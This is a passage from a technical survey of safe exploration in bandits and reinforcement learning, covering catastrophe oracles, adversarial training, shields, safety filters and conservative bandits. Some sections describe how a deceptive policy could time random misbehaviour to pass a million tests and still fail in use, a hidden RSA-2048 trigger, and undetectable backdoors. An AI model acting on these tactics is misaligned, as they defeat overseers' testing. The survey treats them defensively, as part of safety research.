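The follow-up leaves its bound loose on purpose and hopes for something nearer T^(2/3), the rate for similar games in which the learner can't easily observe its losses. Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, study a close relative, in which the learner may look at the loss of any arm at a cost of c each time. They prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, their regret bound can't be improved in the worst case. Tsuchiya and Ito (2024), in *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning*, give this bound, which their own algorithm matches, as

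(cK ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √(T ln K)

With ten arms, c = 1 and a trillion rounds, this is about 0.03% of T, ignoring constants. Tsuchiya and Ito's algorithm also achieves regret of order log T when losses are independent across rounds. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) extends the problem to losses that depend on a randomly drawn input.

In all these versions, however, paying gives the learner only information, and it still suffers the loss of the arm it plays. Tsuchiya and Ito also assume that losses are between 0 and 1, so the T^(2/3) rate shows what might be possible for the capped problem but doesn't by itself cover catastrophes.

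Regret bounds for bandits with unbounded losses still depend on the largest loss. Putta and Agrawal's bounds adapt to sequences in which large losses are sparse, but they still contain the largest loss as a factor. Nearly all of this work concerned expected regret, which averages over runs, although high-probability bounds are more useful for safety. *Scale-free Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* identified no earlier high-probability results for adversarial bandits with unbounded losses.

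Work on heavy-tailed bandits replaces the limit on the maximum loss with a limit on a moment of the loss. *uniINF* (2024) allows infinite variance but requires the average of the loss raised to some power α to stay below σ^α. A catastrophe with a loss of 10²⁰ and a probability of 10⁻²⁰ adds only 1 to the average loss. But for α = 1.5, σ is about 4.6 million, and regret bounds of this kind grow with σ.

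*The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022) models irreparable harm more closely. The learner has a budget, and play stops for good when it reaches zero. The paper assumes that some arm, played forever, has a positive probability of never ruining the learner. This is much weaker than Taylor's assumption of a policy with zero risk. Without such an arm, every strategy is certain to end in ruin. Because the learner spends real budget to learn about the arms, the model suits a gambler or an investor better than a surgical robot, where a single bad trial can be fatal.

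None of these approaches makes rare events easier to find. *Best arm identification in rare events* (Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja, 2023) studies how to find the best of several advertisements when sales are very rare but very profitable. Any reliable method needs a number of trials that grows in inverse proportion to the probability of a sale, so if one view in a million leads to a sale, it needs on the order of millions of views. The paper's algorithm runs 6 to 12 times faster than an existing one but uses 1–13% more trials. To avoid this scaling, a learner needs something like Taylor's guess at where the rare events are.

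Where such a guess should come from is the subject of a literature on simulating rare events. Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, minimize an ordinary loss plus a heavily weighted probability of disaster, with a weight of roughly one over that probability at the best solution. That is essentially Taylor's payoff with the sign reversed, except that the decision is a set of continuous parameters instead of a choice from a list. Here importance sampling runs into what earlier work calls a "curse of circularity": a good sampling distribution depends on which decision turns out to be best, and finding that decision requires a good sampling distribution. (Taylor's model assumes this away by supplying a guess for every policy at the outset.)

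Lam and Meesena prove that redesigning the sampling at every step for the current decision isn't enough for stochastic gradient descent, because the risk and its slope can be exponentially larger at a dangerous decision than at a safe one. In their example, the algorithm estimates an extreme quantile of a normal distribution. From a dangerous starting point, a step size of 10⁻⁵ makes very slow progress, 10⁻⁴ overshoots and then returns slowly, and 10⁻³ overshoots drastically. From a safe starting point, a well-chosen step size works reliably with good sampling, but without it each step needs 10,000 times as many samples to be equally stable.

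A starting point is safe if its risk is, roughly, no higher than that of the best solution. Under further conditions, including convexity, a safe starting point and efficient sampling keep the number of samples from growing exponentially as disasters become rarer. If either is missing, some problems require exponentially many samples. So even in a simulator, where disasters do no harm, the search may need to begin from a decision that is already safe.

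## Testing and filtering a policy that cannot be inspected

Taylor's learner uses simulated disasters to choose among fixed policies. Developers can also use them to find situations in which a single policy fails, then retrain the policy on those situations. Or they can leave the policy alone and add a filter that blocks any action that looks too dangerous. Both methods can treat the policy as a black box, but testing has limits that only knowledge of the policy's internals could remove, and a filter requires knowledge of the environment.

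### The catastrophe oracle

Christiano described the first method in 2016, in a general model of learning with catastrophes. An agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of everything the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, an oracle, which might be a human analyst, can judge whether a transcript is catastrophic. The oracle can also judge invented transcripts, so training can begin before the agent acts in the real world. In a real episode there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure.

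The agent has to earn about as much as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision. Christiano assumes that some policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does.

Before each real episode, the developers run this loop:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and show the transcripts to the oracle.
2. If the oracle calls one catastrophic, train the agent on it with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.
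3. If it calls none catastrophic, start the real episode.

The loop ends because each failure it finds is a mistake by an online learner, and a competent online learner makes a limited number of mistakes. Suppose every decision is a choice between two actions, and one of 100 candidate policies never chooses a catastrophic action. This is a case of realizability, so the earlier limit of six mistakes applies. That limit alone would allow six real catastrophes, but the loop makes the mistakes happen in simulation instead.

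The difficulty is the search in step 1, which takes exponential time. An episode with 100 yes-or-no observations can unfold in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10³⁰. Checking them all at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

One reader objected to the assumption that a safe policy exists. If the oracle judges only what the agent observes, and the environment can do anything a computer program could simulate, then some environment produces the catastrophic observations whatever the agent does. A self-driving car might hit a pedestrian despite perfect driving. No policy is safe by this standard, so the loop would never end.

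The solution is either to limit what the environment can do or to have the oracle evaluate decisions. Christiano's oracle receives the agent's actions as well as its observations, and he wants it to label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible. A policy can meet this standard in any environment if an acceptable action is always available. But the guarantee then covers only bad decisions, so a car whose brakes have failed could still kill someone without violating it.

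The oracle also has to know which decisions are bad. In Heaven or Hell, it would have to know which action leads to Hell, and the impossibility proof depends on the learner not knowing this. If the oracle doesn't know, it can't fault either action, and the agent may enter Hell without making a decision that counts as catastrophic. A powerful AI system might also take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person, so Christiano wants the judge to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training.

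### Replacing the search with an adversary

To avoid the exponential search, Christiano suggests training a second system, the adversary, to play the environment. The adversary wins if the transcript is catastrophic. Each win becomes training data for both systems, and a real episode starts only after the adversary has failed to win a set number of games in a row. *Online Learning 2*, where a bandit learner explores without consequences, describes its method as a form of this "red teaming", with the guessed risk distribution as the red team.

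The method is safe only if the adversary finds every failure that would occur in the real world. Christiano later illustrated how hard this could be by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A year of searching would then find 24 failures, and a thousand times as much computing power would add only ten more. The real world is far more complex than any training procedure, so he expects failures there that the search has missed.

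Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research tried adversarial training on a language model that continued fan fiction. They counted any new sentence that introduced an injury as a catastrophe. They trained a classifier to reject such sentences and had the model generate new ones until the classifier accepted one. Contractors wrote passages meant to fool the classifier, and the team retrained it on those that succeeded.

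Adversarial training doubled the time that contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. But Ziegler called the results a little disappointing in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (Filan, 2022). It did not measurably improve reliability on ordinary inputs, and the classifier was probably still vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

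### What a clean record can rule out

The number of random tests limits how low a failure rate a tester can establish. A policy that fails on a fraction p of inputs passes N independent tests with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 5% when p is 3/N. After N tests without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is at most about 3/N. After a million such tests, the policy could still fail about three times per million uses, or 300 times in 100 million uses.

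*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a proposal that builds on Christiano's work, approaches the same problem from the other side. It treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at first, then updates on the clean tests. After N clean tests, the chance of at least one failure in M uses is M/(N + M + 1). The table applies this to a million clean tests and adds the chance of at least three failures:

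| Uses after testing (M) | At least one failure | At least three failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 100,000,000 | 99% | 97% |

If it takes three failures to cause a disaster, testing gives much better protection, but only while the policy has been used far fewer times than it was tested.

A deceptive policy could take advantage of these odds. Suppose it aims to pass a million tests and then misbehave at least once in 100 million uses, but it can't tell a test from a use. Its best strategy is to misbehave at random about once in 22 million runs. It then passes all the tests with probability 95% and misbehaves at least once in use with probability 99%.

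All these figures apply when the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the tests. If a smooth adversary with σ = 0.01 chooses them instead, a set of inputs with a probability of three in a million during testing can have a probability of up to three in 10,000 in use, which raises the number of possible failures from 300 to 30,000.

### Faults that tests cannot find

A tester who can choose the inputs can do better than random sampling, but not always. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest company can plant a fault in any classifier it trains for a client such that no efficient tester can find even one input on which the faulty and original versions differ. This holds even if the tester queries both versions as often as its computing time allows. The company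 can still trigger the fault at will.

The theorem shows that no efficient method of querying a policy can certify it as safe in general. It concerns deliberate sabotage, though, and doesn't show that ordinary training produces such faults. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways to neutralize a fault without finding it, such as adding random noise to each input. That works only if the client knows roughly how much the trigger changes an input, and too much noise makes the classifier useless.

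*Relaxed adversarial training* gives an example of a hidden failure that needs no outside saboteur. RSA-2048 is a very large number from a factoring contest, and nobody has published its prime factors. A deceptive policy could behave well until its input contained those factors. The policy could easily check for them by multiplying two numbers, but a tester would have to factor RSA-2048 to create the input. If someone publishes the factors, the policy may encounter them in use.

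The proposal relaxes the adversary's task to get around this. Instead of an actual input, the adversary supplies a description, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates two probabilities, and the policy's risk is roughly their product for the worst description:

risk ≈ (probability that the description applies in deployment) × (probability that the policy misbehaves if it does)

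Suppose the overseer estimates a 1% chance that the factors will turn up during deployment and, knowing nothing more, a 10% chance that the policy would then misbehave. The estimated risk is 0.1%, which is too high if the misbehavior would be catastrophic. Testing cannot lower the 10% estimate, because nobody can produce an input containing the factors. To lower it, the overseer needs evidence from inside the policy about what its decisions depend on.

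An opaque policy therefore fails the check by default, which is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty. But the scheme is useful only if some policy is both capable and transparent enough to pass, which *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* identifies as the most critical condition. Even full access may not be enough to detect sabotage. For two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues construct faults that, under further cryptographic assumptions, no efficient tester can detect from the weights and training data.

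### Filtering actions with a cautious theory

A filter examines each action when the policy proposes it, so it has to predict what the action would cause, but not what the policy will do on unseen inputs. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how a filter can put an upper bound on the probability of harm without knowing the true environment.

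The filter uses a list of theories, each of which assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. The list may be infinite, as long as its members can be numbered. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior probability, favoring theories that predicted the data well. The true theory must be on the list with a prior above zero, which is a form of realizability.

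A simple filter would average the theories' estimates of harm, weighted by their posterior probabilities. This average can be too low if the true theory predicts disaster but still has a low posterior. Taking the highest estimate from any theory on the list would be safe, but a long list usually includes some theory that predicts disaster from every action. Bengio and colleagues instead look for a theory that is both cautious and plausible.

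The first theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. For each proposed action, the filter picks the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and estimated probability of harm. After some finite number of observations, this theory's estimate is always at least as high as the true probability of harm.

The proof is short. With enough data, the true theory almost surely becomes more probable than any other. From then on

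P(true) × harm(cautious) ≥ P(cautious) × harm(cautious) ≥ P(true) × harm(true)

where P is the posterior probability and "cautious" refers to the theory that the filter picked. Dividing both ends by P(true) gives the result. For instance, suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.6 and puts the harm at 2%, and a rival has a posterior of 0.3 and puts it at 10%. The products are 0.012 and 0.03, so the filter uses 10%, which is safely above the truth.

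The theorem gives no protection until enough data have arrived. If the true theory has a posterior of only 0.01 and puts the probability of harm at 50%, the product of the two is 0.005. A rival theory with a posterior of 0.9 that puts the probability of harm at 1% has a larger product, 0.009, so the filter accepts an action that actually has a 50% chance of causing harm. Without further assumptions, the theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough.

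### When the data depend on the agent

The second group of theorems does not assume independent data, which an agent rarely has because its actions affect what it observes next. These theorems rely on a limit to how far the data can mislead the filter about the true theory. If the true theory generates the data, one divided by its posterior probability can't increase on average. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. For example, if the prior is 1/1,000 and δ is 1%, there is at least a 99% chance that the posterior never falls below 1/100,000.

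The filter can therefore ignore sufficiently improbable theories. It ranks the theories from most to least probable under the posterior and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set of kept theories contains the true theory in every round. Whenever it does, the highest estimate of harm in the set is at least as high as the true value for every possible action.

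Suppose the filter accepts an action only if every theory in the set gives it a probability of harm of at most C. The chance of any harm over T rounds is then at most δ + CT. With δ = 1%, C = 10⁻⁸ and a million rounds, that is 2%. The bound holds from the first round and for any policy, however it works inside. Protection against catastrophe requires the bound to go to zero as T grows, which happens if δ goes to zero and C shrinks faster than 1/T.

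The number of theories the filter must consider depends on the prior probability of the true theory. If that prior is 1/1,000 and δ = 1%, α has to be below 1/100,000, and the set may contain up to about 100,000 theories, any one of which can be enough to block an action. A common choice of prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit needed to write it down, so a true theory of 1,000 bits has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. For the same δ, α must then be below about 10⁻³⁰³, and the filter has to take extremely improbable theories into account. Nobody knows in advance which theory is true, so nobody knows its prior or how small α must be. If α is too large, the guarantee no longer applies.

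A prior of zero on the true theory is worse. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a filter that includes only two theories, one that the coin is biased towards heads and the other that it is equally biased towards tails. The probability the filter assigns to each theory keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their filters on a bandit problem with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see, and a hidden list of ten bits determines which features add to the reward. All 1,024 possible lists are equally likely at first. Rewards vary at random. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit "explodes" and the episode ends, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 rounds and ends early if the filter rejects every arm. The results are averages over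 10,000 episodes.

With a very small α, the filter from the second theorem rejected almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected very little and deaths were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a filter that averages the theories' estimates, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The filter from the first theorem was about as cautious as the second theorem's filter with a small α, even though its assumption of independent data was false.

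The theorem guarantees here that the filter overestimates harm with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, which guarantees nothing once α is above about 0.001. For larger values of α, the filter still overestimated harm much more often than the theorem guarantees, but the high average came mainly from fairly safe actions. For actions with a 50% chance of an explosion, a filter with a large α usually underestimated the harm, so the average overstated how reliable it was on the actions that mattered most.

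The threshold C also has to suit the length of the run. Many agents died at C = 0.1 even with a comparison filter that used the true theory. If every action carries a 10% risk of death, an agent has a 93% chance of dying within 25 rounds.

The experiment is small enough to calculate every posterior exactly. For a realistic list of theories, the filter would need approximations, probably from a neural network, and the theorems don't cover the errors in them. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in these approximations. They also leave open how to limit excessive caution, but suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help.

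As long as the records of harm are correct, no amount of data can distinguish a theory that predicts when harm occurs from one that predicts when someone records it. If the agent tampers with the records, the new data even favour the second theory. With a small enough α, however, both theories very probably stay in the set until the records first fail. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the filter can block the first attempt to tamper.

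### Shields that learn from violations

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, a filter of this kind is called a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) builds one from a simplified model of the environment and a formal description of what is unsafe. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. Because the shield is built from a model, the agent doesn't have to discover the dangers for itself. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software generates the model from a simulated grid world and computes the shield once, before training starts.

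Without a model, a shield has to learn what is dangerous, and recent designs mostly learn it from the agent's own accidents. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) proposes the simplest version, ShieldPPO, which records every combination of situation and action that has proved catastrophic in a table and blocks it from then on.

This guarantees at most one catastrophe for each dangerous combination, however long the run, but the agent learns that a combination is dangerous only after it causes a catastrophe. The method assumes that situations repeat exactly, that the table fits in memory, and that the agent finds out which action caused the catastrophe. The last assumption is hard to meet, since a crash may have become unavoidable several steps earlier. Shperberg and colleagues suggest running a simulator backwards or having experts investigate,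 as they do after aviation accidents.

The tests of ShieldPPO used a grid world where lava sometimes covers parts of the path. About 94% of episodes had no lava, but there were about 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements, and the agent could learn nothing about one from experience with another. ShieldPPO never repeated a mistake, while every other algorithm repeated at least one within 200 episodes. Only two versions of a strongly risk-averse algorithm had a lower mistake rate, because they hardly moved. When ten agents shared one table, they learned the best route about ten times as fast as agents with separate tables. Sharing is useful for a fleet of cheap robots, because after one robot has an accident, all the others can avoid repeating it.

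The table is useless if no situation recurs exactly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar table on a simulated robot car with about 32 sensor readings, and the table never blocked an action. The paper's own shield, ADVICE, generalizes from similar cases. The car first drives for 1,000 episodes without protection. ADVICE labels actions that led directly to a collision as unsafe and those that completed the task as safe. A neural network then learns to place actions with the same label close together.

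When the car proposes a new action, ADVICE finds the five nearest labelled examples and by default requires four of them to be safe. It raises the requirement to five after a run of accidents and lowers it to three after a period with few accidents. Bethell and colleagues report about 50% fewer collisions than with competing methods.

ADVICE still allows many collisions. In one task with randomly placed obstacles, it had between 50 and 58 per 1,000 episodes, depending on how quickly it adjusted its caution. At 50 per 1,000, the chance of completing 100 episodes without a collision is about 0.6%. These figures exclude collisions in the 1,000 unprotected episodes before the shield starts. Starting the shield earlier reduces those collisions, but it then has fewer examples to learn from and works less well.

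Bethell and colleagues also prove a bound on how often ADVICE misjudges an action. The bound depends on how far apart the network places safe and unsafe examples, relative to the random noise in their positions. If the gap is three times the noise, the bound is 1.1%, which allows about 11 misjudged actions in an episode of 1,000 steps. The proof assumes that the noise is normally distributed and that new cases follow the same pattern as old ones.

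Other designs learn a model of the environment. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) infers a simplified model from past observations and significantly reduces unsafe exploration but does not eliminate it. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its model during training. In most of the test environments, it allowed about as many violations as a shield given the true model, partly because it was more conservative. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) handles hidden changes in how the environment responds, using conformal prediction to account for uncertainty in its predictions. It needs a dataset collected beforehand, and its theory concerns the average rate of harm, so it has the same weakness as other limits on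 averages.

A filter also needs a fallback for when it rejects every action. ADVICE then carries out the agent's original choice, because no alternative looks safer. ShieldPPO switches to a default policy, which may be no safer. The exploding bandit ends the episode, which is harmless only because nothing happens in the simulation after the agent stops. A car on a motorway can't stop so easily, so its filter needs at least one action known in advance to be safe.

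## Starting from an action known to be safe

Suppose Heaven or Hell had a third action, known to bring a modest reward and no harm. A learner could avoid Hell by always choosing this action, but it would never find Heaven. To earn more, the learner must try other actions at an acceptable risk. It can save up enough reward to offset the losses from failed experiments, or it can try only those actions that its knowledge of similar actions shows to be safe.

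### Exploring with savings

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to let revenue fall more than 10% below its current level at any time. A standard bandit algorithm experiments heavily at first and could easily break this limit.

Let μ₀ be the expected reward per round from the current site, the baseline, and let α be the fraction the company can afford to lose. After every round t, the learner must satisfy

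total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t

Any reward above this requirement is surplus. With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, each round with the current site, which is the baseline, adds 0.05 to the surplus, and a round in which a new version earns nothing subtracts 0.45. The learner therefore has to show the current site nine times to offset one such round.

The algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats three steps:

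1. For each version, compute a range that very probably contains its expected reward.
2. Pick the version whose range has the highest upper end.
3. Check whether the requirement would still hold if every version used so far, including this one, earned only the lower end of its range. If so, show the new version. Otherwise, show the current site.

A simpler strategy would show the current site until the savings cover all the regret an ordinary bandit algorithm might have. With four alternatives and a million rounds, that regret is of order 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, and saving enough to cover it takes 40,000 rounds. Conservative UCB saves only as needed, which adds regret of order K/(αμ₀), or 80 in this example. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid extra regret of this order in the worst case, even if the requirement applies only at the end of the run. If an adversary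 sets the rewards of the new versions, the extra regret of their method rises to K/(αμ₀)², or 1,600. They leave open whether a better algorithm could lower it.

The requirement applies to the total reward, not to each round. After 9,000 rounds with the current site, the learner has collected 450 more reward than required, which is enough to cover 1,000 rounds in a row with no reward. That may be fine for a company that only has to pay its bills, but a hospital can't test treatments this way, because patients saved by the old treatment don't make up for deaths caused by a new one.

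*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) applies the requirement to each round separately, so the expected reward of every action the learner takes must be at least 1 − α times the baseline's. Surplus reward from earlier rounds can't compensate for a worse action later, so the learner needs some information about an action before trying it for the first time.

### Moving outward from a safe point

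A learner can infer that an untried action is safe from the known risk of a similar one. Suppose a clinic knows that the risk at its usual dose is 0.1 and accepts any risk up to 0.3, which leaves a safety margin of 0.2. If risk rises by at most 1 per unit of dose, the clinic can increase the dose by 0.2 units without exceeding the limit. It can then measure the risk at the new dose and increase the dose again by as much as the new margin.

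If the risk actually rises by only 0.5 per unit, doses up to 0.4 units above the usual one are acceptable. The first step reaches 0.2, where the margin is 0.1. The next steps reach 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, each covering half the remaining distance to 0.4. A clinic that can measure risk only to within 0.02 has to subtract this error from every margin, so it never gets beyond 0.36.

SafeOpt, from *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), turns this idea into an algorithm for noisy measurements. It looks for the option with the highest value, such as the most effective way to stimulate a patient's spinal cord, and never knowingly tries one whose value is below a safety threshold. Each round has four steps:

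1. Compute a range for the value of each option, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar options tend to have similar values.
2. Add an option to the safe set if the lower end of the range for some safe option, minus L times the distance between the two, is at or above the threshold.
3. Within the safe set, find the options that might be the best and those that might enlarge the set.
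4. Try the one with the widest range.

If the assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt tries only safe options and, after a finite number of trials, finds one within ε of the best option it can reach. Halving ε at least quadruples the number of trials needed for this guarantee.

SafeOpt can't reach every safe option. If very high doses are harmless but slightly lower ones are dangerous, it stops at the edge of the dangerous range. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) avoids this limitation by making stronger assumptions about the starting set of safe actions. For linear constraints, the number its method needs in that set grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

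Under a linear model, a learner can also explore by blending actions. The algorithm in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2019) combines one action known to be safe with exploratory ones, and uses these blends to enlarge the set of safe actions. If the safe action is 0.2 below the limit and the exploratory one might exceed it by 0.8, a blend of 80% safe and 20% exploratory stays within the limit. The blend has to be a single action, like a mixture of two drugs, because choosing between the drugs at random could break the limit in about one round out of five. The algorithm's expected regret is at most of order √T log T.

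*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024) calls a known safe action "absolutely necessary" in its setting, because the constraint applies from the first round. The problem's difficulty depends on the safe action's margin and on how much reward the learner gives up by choosing it.

These methods limit the *expected* harm of an action, which may be too weak a guarantee. Suppose the harm from a treatment is normally distributed across patients, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the limit is 1. The average harm is within the limit, but the harm to 42% of patients exceeds it. *Safety by Design* (2026) limits the harm that actually occurs in each round, with high probability. It assumes that a larger action increases both the average harm and the fluctuations around it. If both are proportional to the dose, halving the dose in this example reduces the share of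 patients above the limit to 1.4%.

### When the assumed limits are wrong

The guarantee for each step depends on L, the assumed limit on how fast risk rises. If the true slope is 2 and the clinic assumes 1, its first step of 0.2 raises the risk by 0.4, twice the margin. Assuming 10 would be safer but would shrink the first step to 0.02. In experiments with algorithms of this kind, *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) found that setting L too high or too low could make exploration worse.

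The learner can't simply estimate L first, because estimating it requires trials that already have to be safe, as *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) points out.

SafeOpt's safety guarantee also depends on the ranges being wide enough. For 100 trials and δ = 5%, the formula in its original proof extends each range about 363 standard deviations in both directions, even if the term measuring the problem's complexity is only 1. With ranges this wide, the learner may never leave its starting set. Every implementation Fiedler and colleagues knew of instead used a rule of thumb, such as two, three or four standard deviations, so the theorem no longer applies.

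They tested SafeOpt with two standard deviations on a randomly generated function, using a correct value of L, and it made at least one unsafe trial in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. The paper offers a version with newer formulas, which give valid but much narrower ranges. These formulas still require a limit on the function's complexity that is hard to justify in practice, so a further version relies on the slope limit for safety instead.

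### Turning any learner's choices into safe ones

SafeOpt combines the searches for good actions and safe ones. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2025) separates them. An ordinary online learner proposes actions, and a second procedure converts each proposal into an action that is safe with high probability.

An action a is safe for an input x if f(a, x) ≤ 0, where f is unknown. In every round, an adversary may choose a new input and new losses, but f stays fixed. The learner sees the loss of every action, along with a noisy measurement of f for the action it took. The method makes four assumptions:

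- The true f belongs to a known class of functions, which is a form of realizability.
- For every input, the learner knows at least one safe action from the start.
- A prediction algorithm can estimate f for the actions taken, with a small total squared error.
- The online learner has low regret even if the set of permitted actions changes from round to round.

Each round then goes as follows:

1. Keep every function in the class that fits the measurements so far.
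2. Form an optimistic set of actions that are safe according to at least one of these functions, and a pessimistic set of actions that are safe according to all of them.
3. Let the online learner propose an action from the optimistic set.
4. Convert the proposal into an action from the pessimistic set, and take it.

For linear constraints, the conversion scales the proposal down. Suppose an action consists of doses of several drugs, and its risk is a weighted sum of the doses, with unknown weights and a limit of 0.2. The learner initially knows that any action of size up to 0.2 is safe. If the online learner proposes an action of size 1, the procedure keeps the proportions and reduces the size to 0.2. Once measurements show that risk in this direction rises by at most 0.4 per unit, the procedure can allow a size of 0.5. Scaling down reduces performance somewhat, but measuring the smaller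 action's risk also provides information about the proposal's risk, because the two are proportional.

In general, the conversion has to balance two quantities. One is the extra loss from the safe action compared with the proposal. The other is the width, meaning how much the remaining functions disagree about the safe action. A large width means that trying the action could teach the learner a lot. For any positive number κ, Sridharan and Yoo define

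V = (extra loss in the worst case) − κ × (expected width)

With probability at least 1 − 3δ, every action in the whole run is safe, and

regret ≤ (sum of V over all rounds) + κ × (cost of learning f) + (regret of the online learner) + (a term of order √(T log(1/δ)))

The bound holds for the best choice of κ. The performance lost while learning f depends on the prediction algorithm's errors and on the eluder dimension, which measures how many actions can still give surprising results after the learner has seen the results of others.

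For linear losses and constraints with d dimensions and a limit of b, the bound is of order (d/b)√T log(T/(dδ)). With d = 2, b = 0.2, δ = 1% and a million rounds, this is about 177,000, or 18% of T, ignoring constants. With b = 0.02, the bound is ten times as large, which exceeds T and makes it useless for a run of this length. Earlier work on this problem had a rate of T^(2/3), and Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh (2025) independently improved it to √T in *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints*.

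Sridharan and Yoo also prove a lower bound for problems with fixed losses, unsafe actions that look as good as the best safe one, and no inputs. If, for some κ, the average of V stays above zero as the run gets longer, no algorithm that is safe in every round can have sublinear regret. The learner gets stuck with a set of safe actions whose risks it can predict exactly but which don't let it prove any other action safe. For example, suppose the only known safe action is a dose of zero. Every possible set of weights predicts zero risk for that dose, so the learner can repeat it forever without learning anything.

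The same problem arises with a list of black-box policies if the safety of one implies nothing about the safety of the others. Running the safe policy then gives the learner no evidence that any other policy is safe, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a simulator.

Since δ appears only inside logarithms, the learner can set it to 1/T. The chance of any unsafe action is then at most 3/T, which goes to zero as the run gets longer, and the regret bound grows by only a constant factor. This guarantee is strong enough for preventing catastrophes if staying within the limit prevents them, for example when the limit is a temperature below which a reactor can't overheat.

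The method works much less well if f measures the probability of a fatal accident. The acceptable risk per round must then shrink faster than 1/T, and the margin shrinks with it, so the linear bound grows faster than T. Also, a learner that sees only whether an accident happened would learn about a one-in-a-million risk mainly from accidents. The method is therefore best suited to dangers with a measurable warning sign, such as rising temperature or the distance to an obstacle.

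### Safe policies when actions have lasting effects

So far, an action in one round has not affected which actions are safe in the next. A Markov decision process removes this restriction by adding a state that changes with the learner's actions. In a constrained version, the learner must also keep a cost below a limit.

Saving up reward is harder in this setting. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that running the baseline policy may not immediately add to the savings. For example, an earlier experiment may have left a robot in a place where the baseline earns little. No algorithm can guarantee that the rewards it actually earns never fall below the baseline's expected rewards, since even the baseline can earn less than expected by chance.

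According to Liaw and Plaut, work that achieves zero violation with a safe fallback generally assumes that the violation in any step is bounded and that the fallback meets the limit with a known margin. The learner can then explore freely with a small probability. Suppose a car is allowed to crash in at most 1% of episodes and has a policy that crashes in only 0.5%. It can run an untested policy in about 0.5% of episodes. Over 1,000 episodes, that is about five untested runs and, even if they all crash, about ten crashes in total.

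This meets the limit on average, but any untested run may be disastrous. The learner also has to observe the costs, and it usually needs a reset after each episode. A simulator can be reset after a crash, but a real car stays damaged. The regret bounds usually grow in inverse proportion to the margin between the baseline's cost and the limit, so a baseline that barely meets the limit leaves little room to learn.

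### Doing nothing when losses have no limit

Liaw and Plaut assume neither a bounded loss nor a known margin. In their model, the learner either abstains or commits. The reward for committing is at most 1 and has no lower limit, but it changes by at most L per unit of distance from the familiar input. The inputs are independent draws from a fixed but unknown distribution, and the learner sees a noisy reward only when it commits.

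The earlier examples show that the learner has to choose where to experiment, since a reckless first trial can cause infinite regret and every input may be too distant to test. Abstaining for a fixed number of rounds first, or committing with only a fixed probability, doesn't prevent the infinite regret.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm experiments only within a distance of ln T from the familiar input. For inputs with n features, it works like this:

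1. Divide this trusted region into cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
2. If an input falls outside the region, abstain.
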